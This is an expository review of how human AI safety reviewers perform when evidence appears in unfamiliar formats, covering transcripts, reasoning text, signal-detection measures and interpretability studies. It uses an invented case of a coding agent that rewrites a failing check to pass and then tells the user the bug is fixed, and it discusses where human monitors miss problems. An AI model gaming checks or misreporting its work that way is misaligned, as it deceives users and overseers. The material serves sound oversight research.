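# How Expert AI Evaluators Perform When Evidence Arrives in Unfamiliar Formats

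## What AI safety reviewers read, and how a loss from a new format is measured

AI safety evaluation is the work of testing an AI model to find out whether it could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into a computer network or by deceiving the people who run it. Computers carry out most of the tests. People still have to read the results and decide what they mean, and a person who does this, judging a model's safety from evidence about it, is a reviewer. (Some organisations also give part of the reading to another model, an AI reviewer.)

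Reviewers get used to how their evidence looks. Someone who has used one log viewer for a year knows roughly where on the screen problems appear. If they read the same log in a different viewer, they may judge it just as well, because their experience taught them about AI models, or they may do worse, because much of what they learned was about the viewer.

Reviewers work inside and outside the companies that build the models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for a new model, and OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews from outside. METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the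 Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in another Anthropic document mostly clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose a coding agent, meaning a model that writes and runs software by itself, has the job of fixing a bug. One automatic check keeps failing. At step 14 the agent rewrites the check so that it always passes, and then tells the user that the bug is gone. (This case is invented.)

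A model report presents a developer's or evaluator's test results for a model. The "system cards" that companies publish with new models are one kind. In these reports, the incident is included in a count, and the reviewer sees a table row showing test tampering in 3 of 200 runs, or 1.5%.

A transcript, or log, is the record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Here the reviewer scrolls past thirteen ordinary steps, reaches the changed line of code, and then reads the agent's cheerful closing message. The reviewer may also have reasoning text (or "chain of thought"), which the model writes before its answer. The plan to change the check may or may not appear there.

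An interpretability display is a picture, list or score meant to show what happens inside a model. For this run, it might be a bar chart with one bar per step. The height of each bar shows the strength of an internal signal that researchers have labelled "getting around a check". The bars stay below 0.1 until step 14, when the signal reaches 0.9.

Transcripts are by far the bulkiest of these. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking exercises, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* also explains why transcripts are worth reading in addition to the pass rate. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and a reviewer who saw only the pass rate would have counted those refusals as inability.

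### Cues and trained formats

Reviewers don't read every line of a novel-length log with equal attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who said they oversee agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb. Spot-checking only works if reviewers have some idea of where to look, and they get that from cues.

A cue is a feature of the evidence that a reviewer has learned to connect with a conclusion. The term comes from research on expertise. In *Trait-based cue Utilization and initial skill acquisition*, Wiggins, Brouwers and colleagues (2014) describe cues as learned relationships between features and events or objects, which let an expert recognise a situation quickly and with little load on working memory. They also point out that people learn some wrong cues, because two things can occur together without being related.

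Some of the cues a reviewer uses are about what the model did, such as an agent editing a file that nobody asked it to touch, and these apply in any layout. Other cues depend on the layout itself, such as failures appearing in the last column or a long grey block usually meaning that the agent got stuck. A reviewer may not know which kind they are relying on. Both kinds work equally well in the reviewer's trained format, which is the layout they have practiced with most.

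Some reviewers may not have a trained format. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a review of risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes a process with "no established template". Someone who reads a handful of long risk documents a year, each organised differently, has had little chance to get used to one layout. If new formats do make reviewers perform worse, the loss is probably easier to detect in people who read logs in the same viewer every day.

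### What counts as a format shift

A format shift changes the presentation of evidence but not the information in it. Keeping the information the same is important, and it is easy to change it by accident.

The standard definition of informational equivalence comes from Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each one from the other. Simon's earlier *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978) put this as a practical test of whether each version can be constructed from the other without loss.

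If a designer turns the coding agent's log from a scrolling list into a tree that branches wherever the agent started a subtask, and the tree keeps every line, the change passes Simon's test and is a format shift. Replacing the log with "3 of 200 runs" fails the test because no one can reconstruct step 14 from that figure. Switching between the log and the bar chart fails in both directions, because the log has no internal signals and the chart has no code. So a transcript reader who does badly with an interpretability display may be missing information they needed rather than struggling with an unfamiliar format.

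A change of content can also look like a format problem. In a user study for *Transferable XAI* (2026), people first learned how an AI system weighed the factors in one prediction task. When they moved to a different task without new explanations, they carried the old weights over and struggled to understand the AI's predictions. One participant did mental arithmetic with factors from the first task. Practice on the first task hurt these people because the content had changed.

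Two versions can be informationally equivalent even if one takes more effort to use. Larkin and Simon therefore add computational equivalence, which also requires that any inference that is quick and easy to draw from one version is as quick and easy to draw from the other. Simon's example is a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, with one line dividing it into two squares and another joining opposite corners of the rectangle. You can work out whether the lines cross inside the rectangle by writing a proof from the axioms of geometry, solving two equations using coordinates, or drawing the figure and looking. All three methods start from the same information, but for most people only the drawing makes the answer immediate.

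A format shift is almost always a computational change of this kind, and the new version might be harder for two different reasons. One is search. Larkin and Simon note that in a plain list, the items a reader has to combine may sit far apart, so the reader has to go down the list to find them. Even experienced readers find it a nuisance when an instruction is on line 40 and its consequence is on line 3,000.

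The other reason is recognition, which depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon model knowledge as a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. A rule applies only when the evidence matches the form of its condition. In their example, a person who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman letters knows both alphabets but will still have great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters. They report no measurements for this, but most people who have tried something similar will believe it. They presume that training can solve the problem, but only if the reader learns a whole new set of rules for the new form.

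The familiarity cost is the drop in performance that comes from a reader's lack of practice with a format, rather than from the format being harder for everyone. Larkin and Simon's account gives a reason to expect this cost, but no estimate of its size for people reading AI evidence. Their account also allows for readers to avoid it by translating a poor representation into a better one before they start to think. For example, a reviewer with enough time might copy an unfamiliar table into their usual spreadsheet and then perform as well as usual. Any test of reviewers should therefore limit their time or at least record it.

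### Routine and adaptive experts

Experience might also protect people, though this could depend on what sort of expert they have become. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) contrasts an amateur gardener, who raises Saint Paulia flowers by a fixed recipe in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control, with a farmer who grows rice outdoors through odd weather and plant disease. Both get good results. The gardener is a routine expert, fast and accurate for as long as conditions hold. The farmer is an adaptive expert, who has had to work out why the methods succeed and can change them when something goes wrong.

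The psychologists Hatano and Inagaki suggest that people tend to develop routine expertise when the thing they work on is highly standardised, when rewards depend so heavily on the result that nobody wants to risk a variation, and when the people around them value promptness over understanding. They acknowledge that this is speculation based on scanty evidence. The models that AI safety reviewers study misbehave in many different ways, which would discourage routine expertise, but the layout of the evidence may never vary and a mistake could have serious consequences, which would encourage it.

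Routine and adaptive experts both do their usual work well, so you can't tell them apart by watching them do it. The difference should appear when the format changes, with a large drop in performance for routine experts and a small one for adaptive experts.

Even routine skill can transfer to a new format, though. Hatano and Inagaki describe abacus masters whose expertise was very narrow. They could repeat a series of 15 digits forwards or backwards, but could remember only the usual seven or so letters or fruit names. Yet Hatano and Inagaki also report that abacus lessons made third-graders faster and more accurate at adding and subtracting on paper, because the two formats share steps such as single-digit sums. The children did not understand carrying and borrowing any better. Reading logs in one viewer presumably shares many steps with reading them in another, so we can't assume that reviewers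 lose their skill when the viewer changes.

### Separating skill from readiness to raise an alarm

The percentage of correct answers is a poor score for measuring a loss in performance. Suppose researchers build a test from problem cases, where the model did something dangerous, and harmless cases. Flagging a problem case counts as a hit, and flagging a harmless one counts as a false alarm. A nervous reviewer who flags nearly everything gets many of both.

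Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, deals with this by assuming that every case produces some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmless cases scatter around one average and problem cases around a higher one. The reviewer raises an alarm whenever suspicion passes a certain level, the response threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

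d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 10% into −1.28. So a reviewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. A reviewer who cannot tell problem cases from harmless ones has a d′ of 0.

A related number, c, measures where a reviewer sets the threshold. It is the negative of the average of the same two z values. A reviewer who leans neither way has a c of 0, and one who is reluctant to raise an alarm has a positive c.

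Suppose an unfamiliar layout makes the reviewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms more cautious and changes nothing else. If c rises from 0 to 0.5, their hits fall to about 78% and their false alarms to about 4%. They now miss more than twice as many dangerous cases, but d′ is still 2.56. This is a safety problem, but more practice at reading the layout may not help, while telling the reviewer to flag more cases might fix it quickly. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same confusion in factories, where inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold, and the remedies factories adopted for it would fail if their sensitivity had declined instead.

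d′ is independent of the threshold only if reviewers' suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for problem cases and harmless ones. Researchers can check this by asking reviewers to rate their suspicion on a scale of, say, one to six, but not from yes-or-no answers alone. The formula also fails when a reviewer's hit or false-alarm rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. A perfect score then gives a d′ of 3.38 on a test with ten cases of each kind, and 5.16 on a test with a hundred of each. A short, easy test therefore limits everyone to a low maximum d′ and can hide a difference between formats.

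### The crossed design

If reviewers who trained on format A do worse on format B, the reason might be that they lack practice with B or that B is a bad format. Testing more reviewers trained on A cannot show which explanation is right.

A crossed design adds a second group that trained on B and tests both groups on both formats. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, since some people pick up cues faster than others. In a flight simulator, Wiggins and colleagues found that students who scored high on cue use in a driving-related test landed on average 0.37 km from the target, compared with 0.53 km for the rest. No one should see the same case twice, so each case appears in format A for half the people and in format B for the other half.

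Here is an invented set of results:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A-trained reviewers | 90% hits, 10% false alarms, d′ 2.56 | 80% hits, 20% false alarms, d′ 1.68 |
| B-trained reviewers | 84% hits, 16% false alarms, d′ 1.99 | 85% hits, 15% false alarms, d′ 2.07 |

In all four cells c is 0, so the threshold plays no part. The A-trained group loses 0.88 when it moves to B. Call the familiarity cost f, and call the extra difficulty of B for everyone h. The A-trained group pays both on moving to B. The B-trained group pays f on moving to A but gets h back, because A is the easier format, and its loss is only 0.08:

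f + h = 0.88

f − h = 0.08

Adding the two equations gives 2f = 0.96, so the loss from unfamiliarity, f, is 0.48, and h is the remaining 0.40. Without the B-trained group, someone would probably have attributed the whole 0.88 to unfamiliarity, nearly double the correct figure.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If B were easier for everyone by 0.60, with the same familiarity loss of 0.48, the A-trained group would score 0.12 higher on B than on A. The higher score would hide the familiarity loss, which would still cancel most of B's benefit until the reviewers had practised.

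The sums assume that unfamiliarity lowers scores equally whether reviewers switch from A to B or from B to A, which can't be checked with only four numbers. Training on B may teach habits that carry over to A more than training on A carries over to B. Scores from a third group with no training in either format would give a separate estimate of how much harder B is.

The experiment also has to be big enough. With one reviewer per group, and 50 problem cases and 50 harmless ones in each format, the standard error on that 0.48 would be about 0.3, so a result of that size could easily be luck. Ten reviewers per group would reduce the standard error to about 0.1, not counting differences between reviewers.

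### The direct evidence so far

Searches of the preprint literature up to early December 2026 found no experiment that trained AI safety reviewers on one format and then tested them on another, though a company or institute may have run one privately. The public literature does include a couple of small studies in which people read agent transcripts in two different displays.

In the closest study, *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's log as an interactive diagram. They wrote one multiple-choice question about each of ten real logs, asking what the agent had done or where and why it had gone wrong. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered all ten questions, five with the diagram and five with the plain text output of the agent's own program. They got 95% right with the diagram, taking 44.0 seconds per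 question, and 76% right with the text, taking 99.7 seconds.

That is a large gain from a display too new for anyone to have trained on before, and it counts against the idea that an unfamiliar layout must make people worse. It doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused no loss, because Yan and colleagues did not vary how much practice people had with either display, and a good enough diagram can beat plain text despite such a loss. The participants also weren't judging safety, and multiple-choice answers give no false-alarm rate.

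A second study found hardly any difference. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The participants were right 72.9% of the time with the existing display and 77.1% with a new one, which added a checklist of the task's requirements and links into the log. Each percentage rests on 48 judgements, so the difference is only two judgements. The published confidence scores imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and raised two false alarms with the existing display and none with the new one. When all the answers are pooled, with the usual correction for zero false alarms, d′ rises from 1.38 to 2.15. Such a large rise from two judgements is a good reason to distrust d′ from samples this small.

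The new display did make people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old display. But the new display changed the content as well as the format. It added a checklist, which showed a green tick wherever the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement.

In an earlier round of the same project, twelve other people tried three rough designs for summarising a log. One said that "jumping back and forth between mental models was a bit of a struggle", and another complained of having to rewire their brain to use a flowchart. These comments suggest that unfamiliarity made the designs harder to use, or at least made them feel harder. But the flowchart also had the lowest error-finding rate of the three designs, so it may simply have been a bad way to show a log.

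## People reading model reasoning and agent transcripts

When researchers asked people a basic question about a model's reasoning text, which sentences depend on which others, they did barely better than guessing. Reviewers can start reading this text without training because it is written in ordinary, often chatty sentences, and everyone has spent a lifetime reading other people's explanations. If practice with a format protects accuracy, reasoning text should be the kind of AI evidence that people judge most accurately.

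### Finding the sentence that mattered

The test comes from Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They needed correct answers to score people against, so they ran an experiment on the models. A model solved a problem, and they split its reasoning text into sentences. They picked a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left the others in place, and had the model write the target again. If the new version meant something different, the target depended on the deleted sentence. They repeated this for every earlier sentence except the one just before the target.

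The model always chose the most likely next word, so random variation couldn't explain a change. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new versions out of 10. A score of 2 or lower counted as different, 8 or higher counted as the same, and scores in between were not counted. Levy and colleagues checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose between four earlier sentences:

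- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a suggestion to start by understanding the components

The right answer is C. Without it, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only one that mentions 60 metres, but deleting it makes no real difference, presumably because the model still has the original problem, which also gives the distance.

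Eighty people, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions like this. The reasoning came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on school mathematics. Each question included a hint showing how the target would begin if the crucial sentence were missing. The average score was 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Participants did seem to be trying, since they could earn bonuses for high scores and typically spent 44 seconds on a question. Spending longer didn't make a correct answer more likely.

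Agreement between readers was also a weak sign of accuracy. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of them, or 40% (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so the popular answers may be slightly informative, but a team of reviewers who all agreed would have little reason to feel confident.

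Education and experience with AI made little difference to scores. People with a science or technology background scored 28%, and the others scored 30%. Those with a master's degree scored 29%, and those with a bachelor's scored 28%. The 68 people who already knew about reasoning text scored 29%, and the 12 who didn't scored 30%. These comparisons are narrow because everyone had a degree and nobody had to read reasoning text for a living.

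Participants also got faster during the test, from about 81 seconds per question to about 43, while their accuracy hardly changed. Levy and colleagues don't mention telling participants whether their answers were right, so we can't conclude much from this about whether proper training would help.

### A familiar format with misleading cues

The format was very familiar, and that familiarity, rather than any unfamiliarity, seems to have misled the readers. In a human explanation, a sentence that uses a number usually depends on the earlier sentence that stated it, and "let me break this down" is padding, but neither was true for the sprint question.

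The scores for the two models fit this explanation. People got 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. Guessing would get about 25%, so something in the Qwen texts probably drew people towards wrong answers. But judging from the averages, there were only about 26 Qwen questions, and people might have scored closer to 25% on a different 26.

The test also may not measure understanding of the reasoning. When a fact appears in two places, deleting either copy changes nothing, so neither copy counts as a cause. A participant who picks B in the sprint question may understand what information the model needs but not realise that it appears twice.

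Other answers seem nearly impossible to foresee. In a question about the price of 16 glasses, the model works out the total and then writes "Wait, is that right?" This sentence depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to stating the total. Most participants thought it depended on the calculation of the discounted price. Maybe the model was close to writing either sentence, and a small change was enough to determine which. Deleting any of the other three options didn't have this effect, so it isn't completely arbitrary, but it's hard to see what a reader could have noticed.

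The result is at most suggestive for AI safety reviewers, because the participants weren't reviewers and the problems were school mathematics. Finding a causal dependence is also a different task from spotting misconduct. If the coding agent that rewrote its failing check had stated the plan in its reasoning text, a reviewer could recognise the problem without knowing which earlier sentence led to it. The test is more relevant when a reviewer has to explain the behaviour, for example by deciding whether an ambiguous instruction led the agent to tamper with the check, and a plausible explanation could easily be wrong there.

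Levy and colleagues also tested only one format. They didn't show anyone the same reasoning as a diagram or in a less human-looking style, so nobody knows whether a less familiar format would make readers more careful or just confuse them.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Readers might reasonably trust reasoning text more when its final answer and arithmetic are correct. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably these two cues indicate valid reasoning. They trained small models on artificial word problems, for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. Such checks are rarely possible with ordinary text.

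One of their problems asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh full of manatees. One step of the solution adds the number of a manatee's salivary glands to the number of another of its organs. The number of salivary glands happens to equal the number of manatees in the marsh, so a model could add the number of manatees by mistake and still get the right sum. The program would reject that step, but a person skimming the numbers would probably accept it.

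The models were trained only on valid reasoning for problems with up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, the models got 58% right, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid texts had correct grammar and arithmetic, and their only error was using the wrong quantities.

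Puduppully and colleagues trained models on reasoning that belonged to other problems. The models still answered about 82% of problems of a familiar size correctly, mostly the short ones, but they never produced a valid line of reasoning.

The models are tiny by current standards (124 million parameters), and no people took part. Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its text is invalid. Still, a reviewer who learned from easy cases that a correct answer means sound reasoning would be relying on a cue that fails on hard ones. The layout stays the same throughout, so a test that varied only the format would miss this failure.

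### Measuring legibility

Developers want to know whether reasoning text is becoming harder to read, and they mostly measure this without human readers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a rubric that an AI grader uses to score each reasoning text from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the text, which must be in the same language as the user's request. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer.

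The grader scores only reasoning from hard problems that the model got right. On an easy problem the model might not need to write its reasoning down, and on a failed one the text might be muddled only because the problem was too hard for the model. To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues deliberately degraded good texts. Encoding a text or rewriting it in an invented language at least halved its legibility score, and removing important steps lowered its coverage.

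All five models that Emmons and colleagues tested, all from 2025, scored above 95% for both legibility and coverage. DeepSeek-R1 got 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage, while people scored 37.8% on its reasoning in the deletion test. The problems were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent, because a text can be easy to follow and still mislead people about what depended on what. Emmons and colleagues don't claim that the rubric measures whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

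Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a different measure called transfer utility. They gave a weak model longer and longer opening parts of a strong model's reasoning, up to the whole text, and averaged its accuracy at finishing the problem from each one. For example, a weak model that gets 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% right after seeing one, two, three and four quarters of a text averages 50%. If the text leaves the important steps until the end, the model might get 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%, which averages 30%. (These numbers are invented, and the real measure uses steps of 2% instead of quarters.) A companion score measures how evenly the useful information is spread through the text.

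They applied this to about 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 openly available models. According to their abstract, the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. That fits the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, which answered 81% of the problems correctly and came 11th. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, third for accuracy, came first for transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1, with about the same accuracy as Kimi-K2-Thinking, came third. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. More accurate models therefore tended to have lower transfer utility, but a developer could clearly build a strong model with high transfer utility.

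The measure has some practical value for AI reviewers. When weak models judged whether mathematical reasoning was correct, they raised fewer false alarms on texts from models with high transfer utility. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for text length, probably because the weak models didn't know enough science.

Neither measure can replace a test with people. GPT-OSS-120B scores 99.7% on the legibility rubric but ranks second to last on transfer utility. Longer texts also tend to have higher transfer utility, but a text that helps a weak model by spelling everything out over thousands of words may be tedious for a human reviewer. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that legibility for people could be different and leave it for future work.

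### When reasoning text stops looking human

Some reasoning text is already hard for people to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) collects several reports of this. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, said it had "poor readability and language mixing" and switched between English and Chinese. A 2025 study by Jose found that leading models sometimes write apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise sensible reasoning, and that removing it made them perform considerably worse. Models seem to drift into unreadable text when developers reward them for correct answers on new kinds of reasoning problem, because that reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the reasoning.

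This strange text would be a fully unfamiliar format for a human reviewer, like Larkin and Simon's example of Russian in Roman letters. It counts as a format shift only if someone could translate it back into plain English without losing anything. Otherwise, practice would not help.

A search in December 2026 found no test of how well people can read reasoning text that has drifted in this way. The closest was a 2025 study by Bhambri and colleagues, which asked people whether reasoning texts were interpretable, according to Roytburg and colleagues. Jose's study used an AI judge to look for meaningless text.

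*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* also mentions work in which researchers prompted models to compress text, with little loss, into a form that models can read but people can't. An experimenter might be able to run a proper test by using the original and compressed versions as the two formats in a crossed design.

### How people and scanners review transcripts

The first problem with agent transcripts is their volume, and the second is their readability. People usually deal with the volume by having software do most of the reading. Two guides published in 2026 describe how to do this, but their authors overlap, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

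Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend this order of work: decide what the analysis is for, organise the logs in a database, explore them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, such as a keyword search or a language model following written instructions.

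People explore the transcripts themselves, at least at the start, and the guide warns against rushing this. It suggests reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. It also advises reviewers to look for cases likely to be informative, such as runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may mean the agent found a shortcut. When something looks interesting, the five or so messages before and after it can be more useful than the whole transcript.

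The guide's running example is a set of hacking exercises on which a model did unexpectedly badly. A few transcripts showed that the agent sometimes refused to continue. A keyword scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed some refusals because models phrase them in many ways. So Dubois and colleagues wrote a scanner in which a language model sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 samples labelled by a researcher, it chose the right category 99% of the time. Refusals are relatively easy to recognise, though, so it would be unreasonable to expect 99% accuracy on something as subtle as deception.

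They built this scanner with Inspect Scout, an open-source library for searching transcripts and running scanners on them. For each transcript, the tool shows the scanner's verdict, an explanation, and references to the messages that support it. The references are needed because scanners sometimes report things that clearly aren't in the log. A reviewer who works this way reads a verdict with some supporting excerpts and may never see the full transcript, so the evidence differs in content as well as format. The scanner's verdict may also influence the reviewer's judgement, so the guide advises that people who label transcripts to validate a scanner shouldn't see its output first.

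The other guide, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), proposes four principles. Evaluators should decide which claim they are testing, make sure the log contains everything they need to make the judgement, validate their labels against human readers on fresh cases, and measure how the labels relate to the results.

They tested this on a benchmark for airline customer service agents, using Docent, a platform for searching and analysing transcripts with AI judges. The judges flagged tasks where the official marking seemed wrong, and people then checked each one. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. After the faulty tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that an agent could solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A reviewer who had only the score table could not have discovered these faults, however well they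 knew its layout.

Their second principle is also relevant to any change of format. What an agent saw may be spread across the test, the software around the model, and the company that provides the model, and a new transcript viewer could easily omit one of these parts. Reasoning text can also be incomplete. Roytburg and colleagues excluded the main commercial models because their providers release only summaries of the reasoning.

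Neither guide has much evidence about formats themselves. Dubois and colleagues end with nine open questions, including which ways of logging an agent's actions are best suited to analysis. Others are how much a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer, how much its output varies between runs, and how large a validation sample should be. Kirgis and colleagues want logging formats to be compatible, but think the variety of tools is useful for now because it may stop the field from settling on a bad one.

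None of the nine questions is about human readers getting used to a layout. The guide advises evaluators to validate a scanner again whenever they change the model behind it, because different models may respond differently to the same instructions, but it has no equivalent advice for a person who switches to a new viewer. Such advice may be unnecessary, since people might adapt within an hour, but nobody seems to have tested how long they take.

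### Raw, summarised and restructured transcripts

A few studies have compared ways of showing people a transcript, though mostly to find out which display is better.

*Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who use AI agents, notes that a plain log in time order suits someone who wants to follow a run from start to finish. Comparing two findings is harder, because they may be far apart and the reader has to remember one while looking for the other. Abandoned ideas are also hard to recover. Participants coped by building their own tables and graphs. Larkin and Simon's account allows for this sort of translation, and the participants' response suggests that people don't simply put up with a format that doesn't suit their question, at least when they have time.

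Summaries are quicker to read but can be wrong. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that, according to its summary, found a product meeting every requirement, when it had failed to apply the right filters and missed a qualifying option. A reader could discover this only by checking the run. Many of the developers Yan and colleagues interviewed distrusted agents' summaries for much the same reason and preferred to see what the agent had done.

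Restructured displays have helped people answer factual questions. Yan and colleagues found a gain with their diagram, and *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that eight people answered 93% of questions about agent runs correctly with a new interface, compared with 80% with an existing dashboard. They were also about a minute faster on some kinds of question. But in each study, the researchers had designed the display that did better and written the questions. Looking up what an agent did is also easier than judging whether it was acceptable.

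*AgentGUI* describes its study as measuring how well the interfaces support comprehension, rather than familiarity with a particular one. That is a sensible aim for testing a product, but it means the study can't show how a new interface affects someone who has used the old dashboard every day for a year.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) is a larger study, in which 125 students looked for planted errors in mathematical explanations. Each student saw either plain reasoning text or one of three interactive versions, such as a graph. Random assignment makes the comparison of the four formats fair, but the study has a similar limit to the previous one because each student used only one format and never had to switch.

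Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summary designs before their final display, and the results give the most useful hints about familiarity. When the agent's answer was wrong, the twelve participants noticed in 9 of 23 cases with a flowchart, 12 of 23 with a short text containing links to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of requirements. Each design was used with different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may just have been harder.

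Half of the participants said at least once that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. As with the sprint question, people saw that a story made sense and took that as a sign that it was true. A tidy flowchart may encourage this because it shows the overall plan but hides the step where the plan went wrong.

Eight of the twelve participants had used the agent's original display in an earlier study, and it was still available next to the new designs. Participants ranked it last for general preference but first for helping them check the agent's work. They went back to it eight times while using the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the linked text.

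People may have returned to the layout they knew when they had to be sure. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the original's high ranking to its detail, which is at least as likely, because the summaries left things out. Comparing the eight experienced people with the four new ones might help separate the two explanations, but the groups are too small to settle much.

In the final study, half of the participants mentioned that the redesigned display took a lot of learning. They still found errors faster with it than with the original, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271. A display can feel difficult and still save time on first use, so reviewers' complaints about a new layout are weak evidence that their work has got worse.

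A good layout only helps people who keep reading. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a small study in which four software engineers paid less and less attention to an AI assistant as a task went on, and overlooked details in its output. Reviewers whose attention fades in this way could miss a problem as easily in a familiar viewer as in a new one. A new layout might temporarily restore their attention, so a test that lasts only an hour would overstate its benefit.

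## Auditors given different interpretability displays and tools

Reasoning text looks familiar to everyone, but few people have experience reading pictures of a neural network's internals. Most participants in studies of interpretability displays are probably seeing that kind of display for the first time. These studies can show which displays beginners read well, but they provide much less evidence about how a reviewer who has learned one display will perform with another.

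### Hidden faults in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early, large comparison of displays. They planted twelve trojans in an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a particular trigger. Because they had planted the faults, they knew the correct answers and could score people against them.

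Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted onto a photograph. A smiley face, for example, made the network label the photograph a bullfrog 96% of the time. Another four were styles applied to the whole photograph. Restyling a photograph after a picture of a jaguar made the network label it a vizsla, a breed of dog. The last four were ordinary objects already in the photograph. The network labeled photographs containing a fork as cicadas, but only 31% of the time.

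Casper and colleagues first tested 16 tools that draw heat maps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that influenced the network. The task was easy because the images already contained a pasted trigger. Only one tool consistently beat a simple program that outlines edges.

The nine visualisation methods in the main test had the harder task of reconstructing the trigger without any picture that contained it. Most of them adjust an artificial image until the network responds strongly with the wrong category. The resulting images range from something like television static to something a person might recognise. One method, SNAFUE, searches a large set of real image fragments for ones that affect the network in a similar way.

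A thousand participants were split into ten separate groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, ten per question, and the tenth saw the images from all nine methods together. For each question, participants chose which of eight possible triggers the images resembled. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings to the right one, and random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

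There was no convincing evidence that three of the methods helped. The best were SNAFUE and two methods that use an image generator to make patches that fool the network, but people using any one of these found the right answer no more than half the time. The tenth group, which saw about 90 images per question in nine different styles, did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. The variety therefore didn't obviously harm beginners' performance.

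Scores above 12.5% don't always mean that a display worked. TABOR, one of the poor methods, produced essentially noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that this noise sometimes happened to look more like the right texture than like the other seven options.

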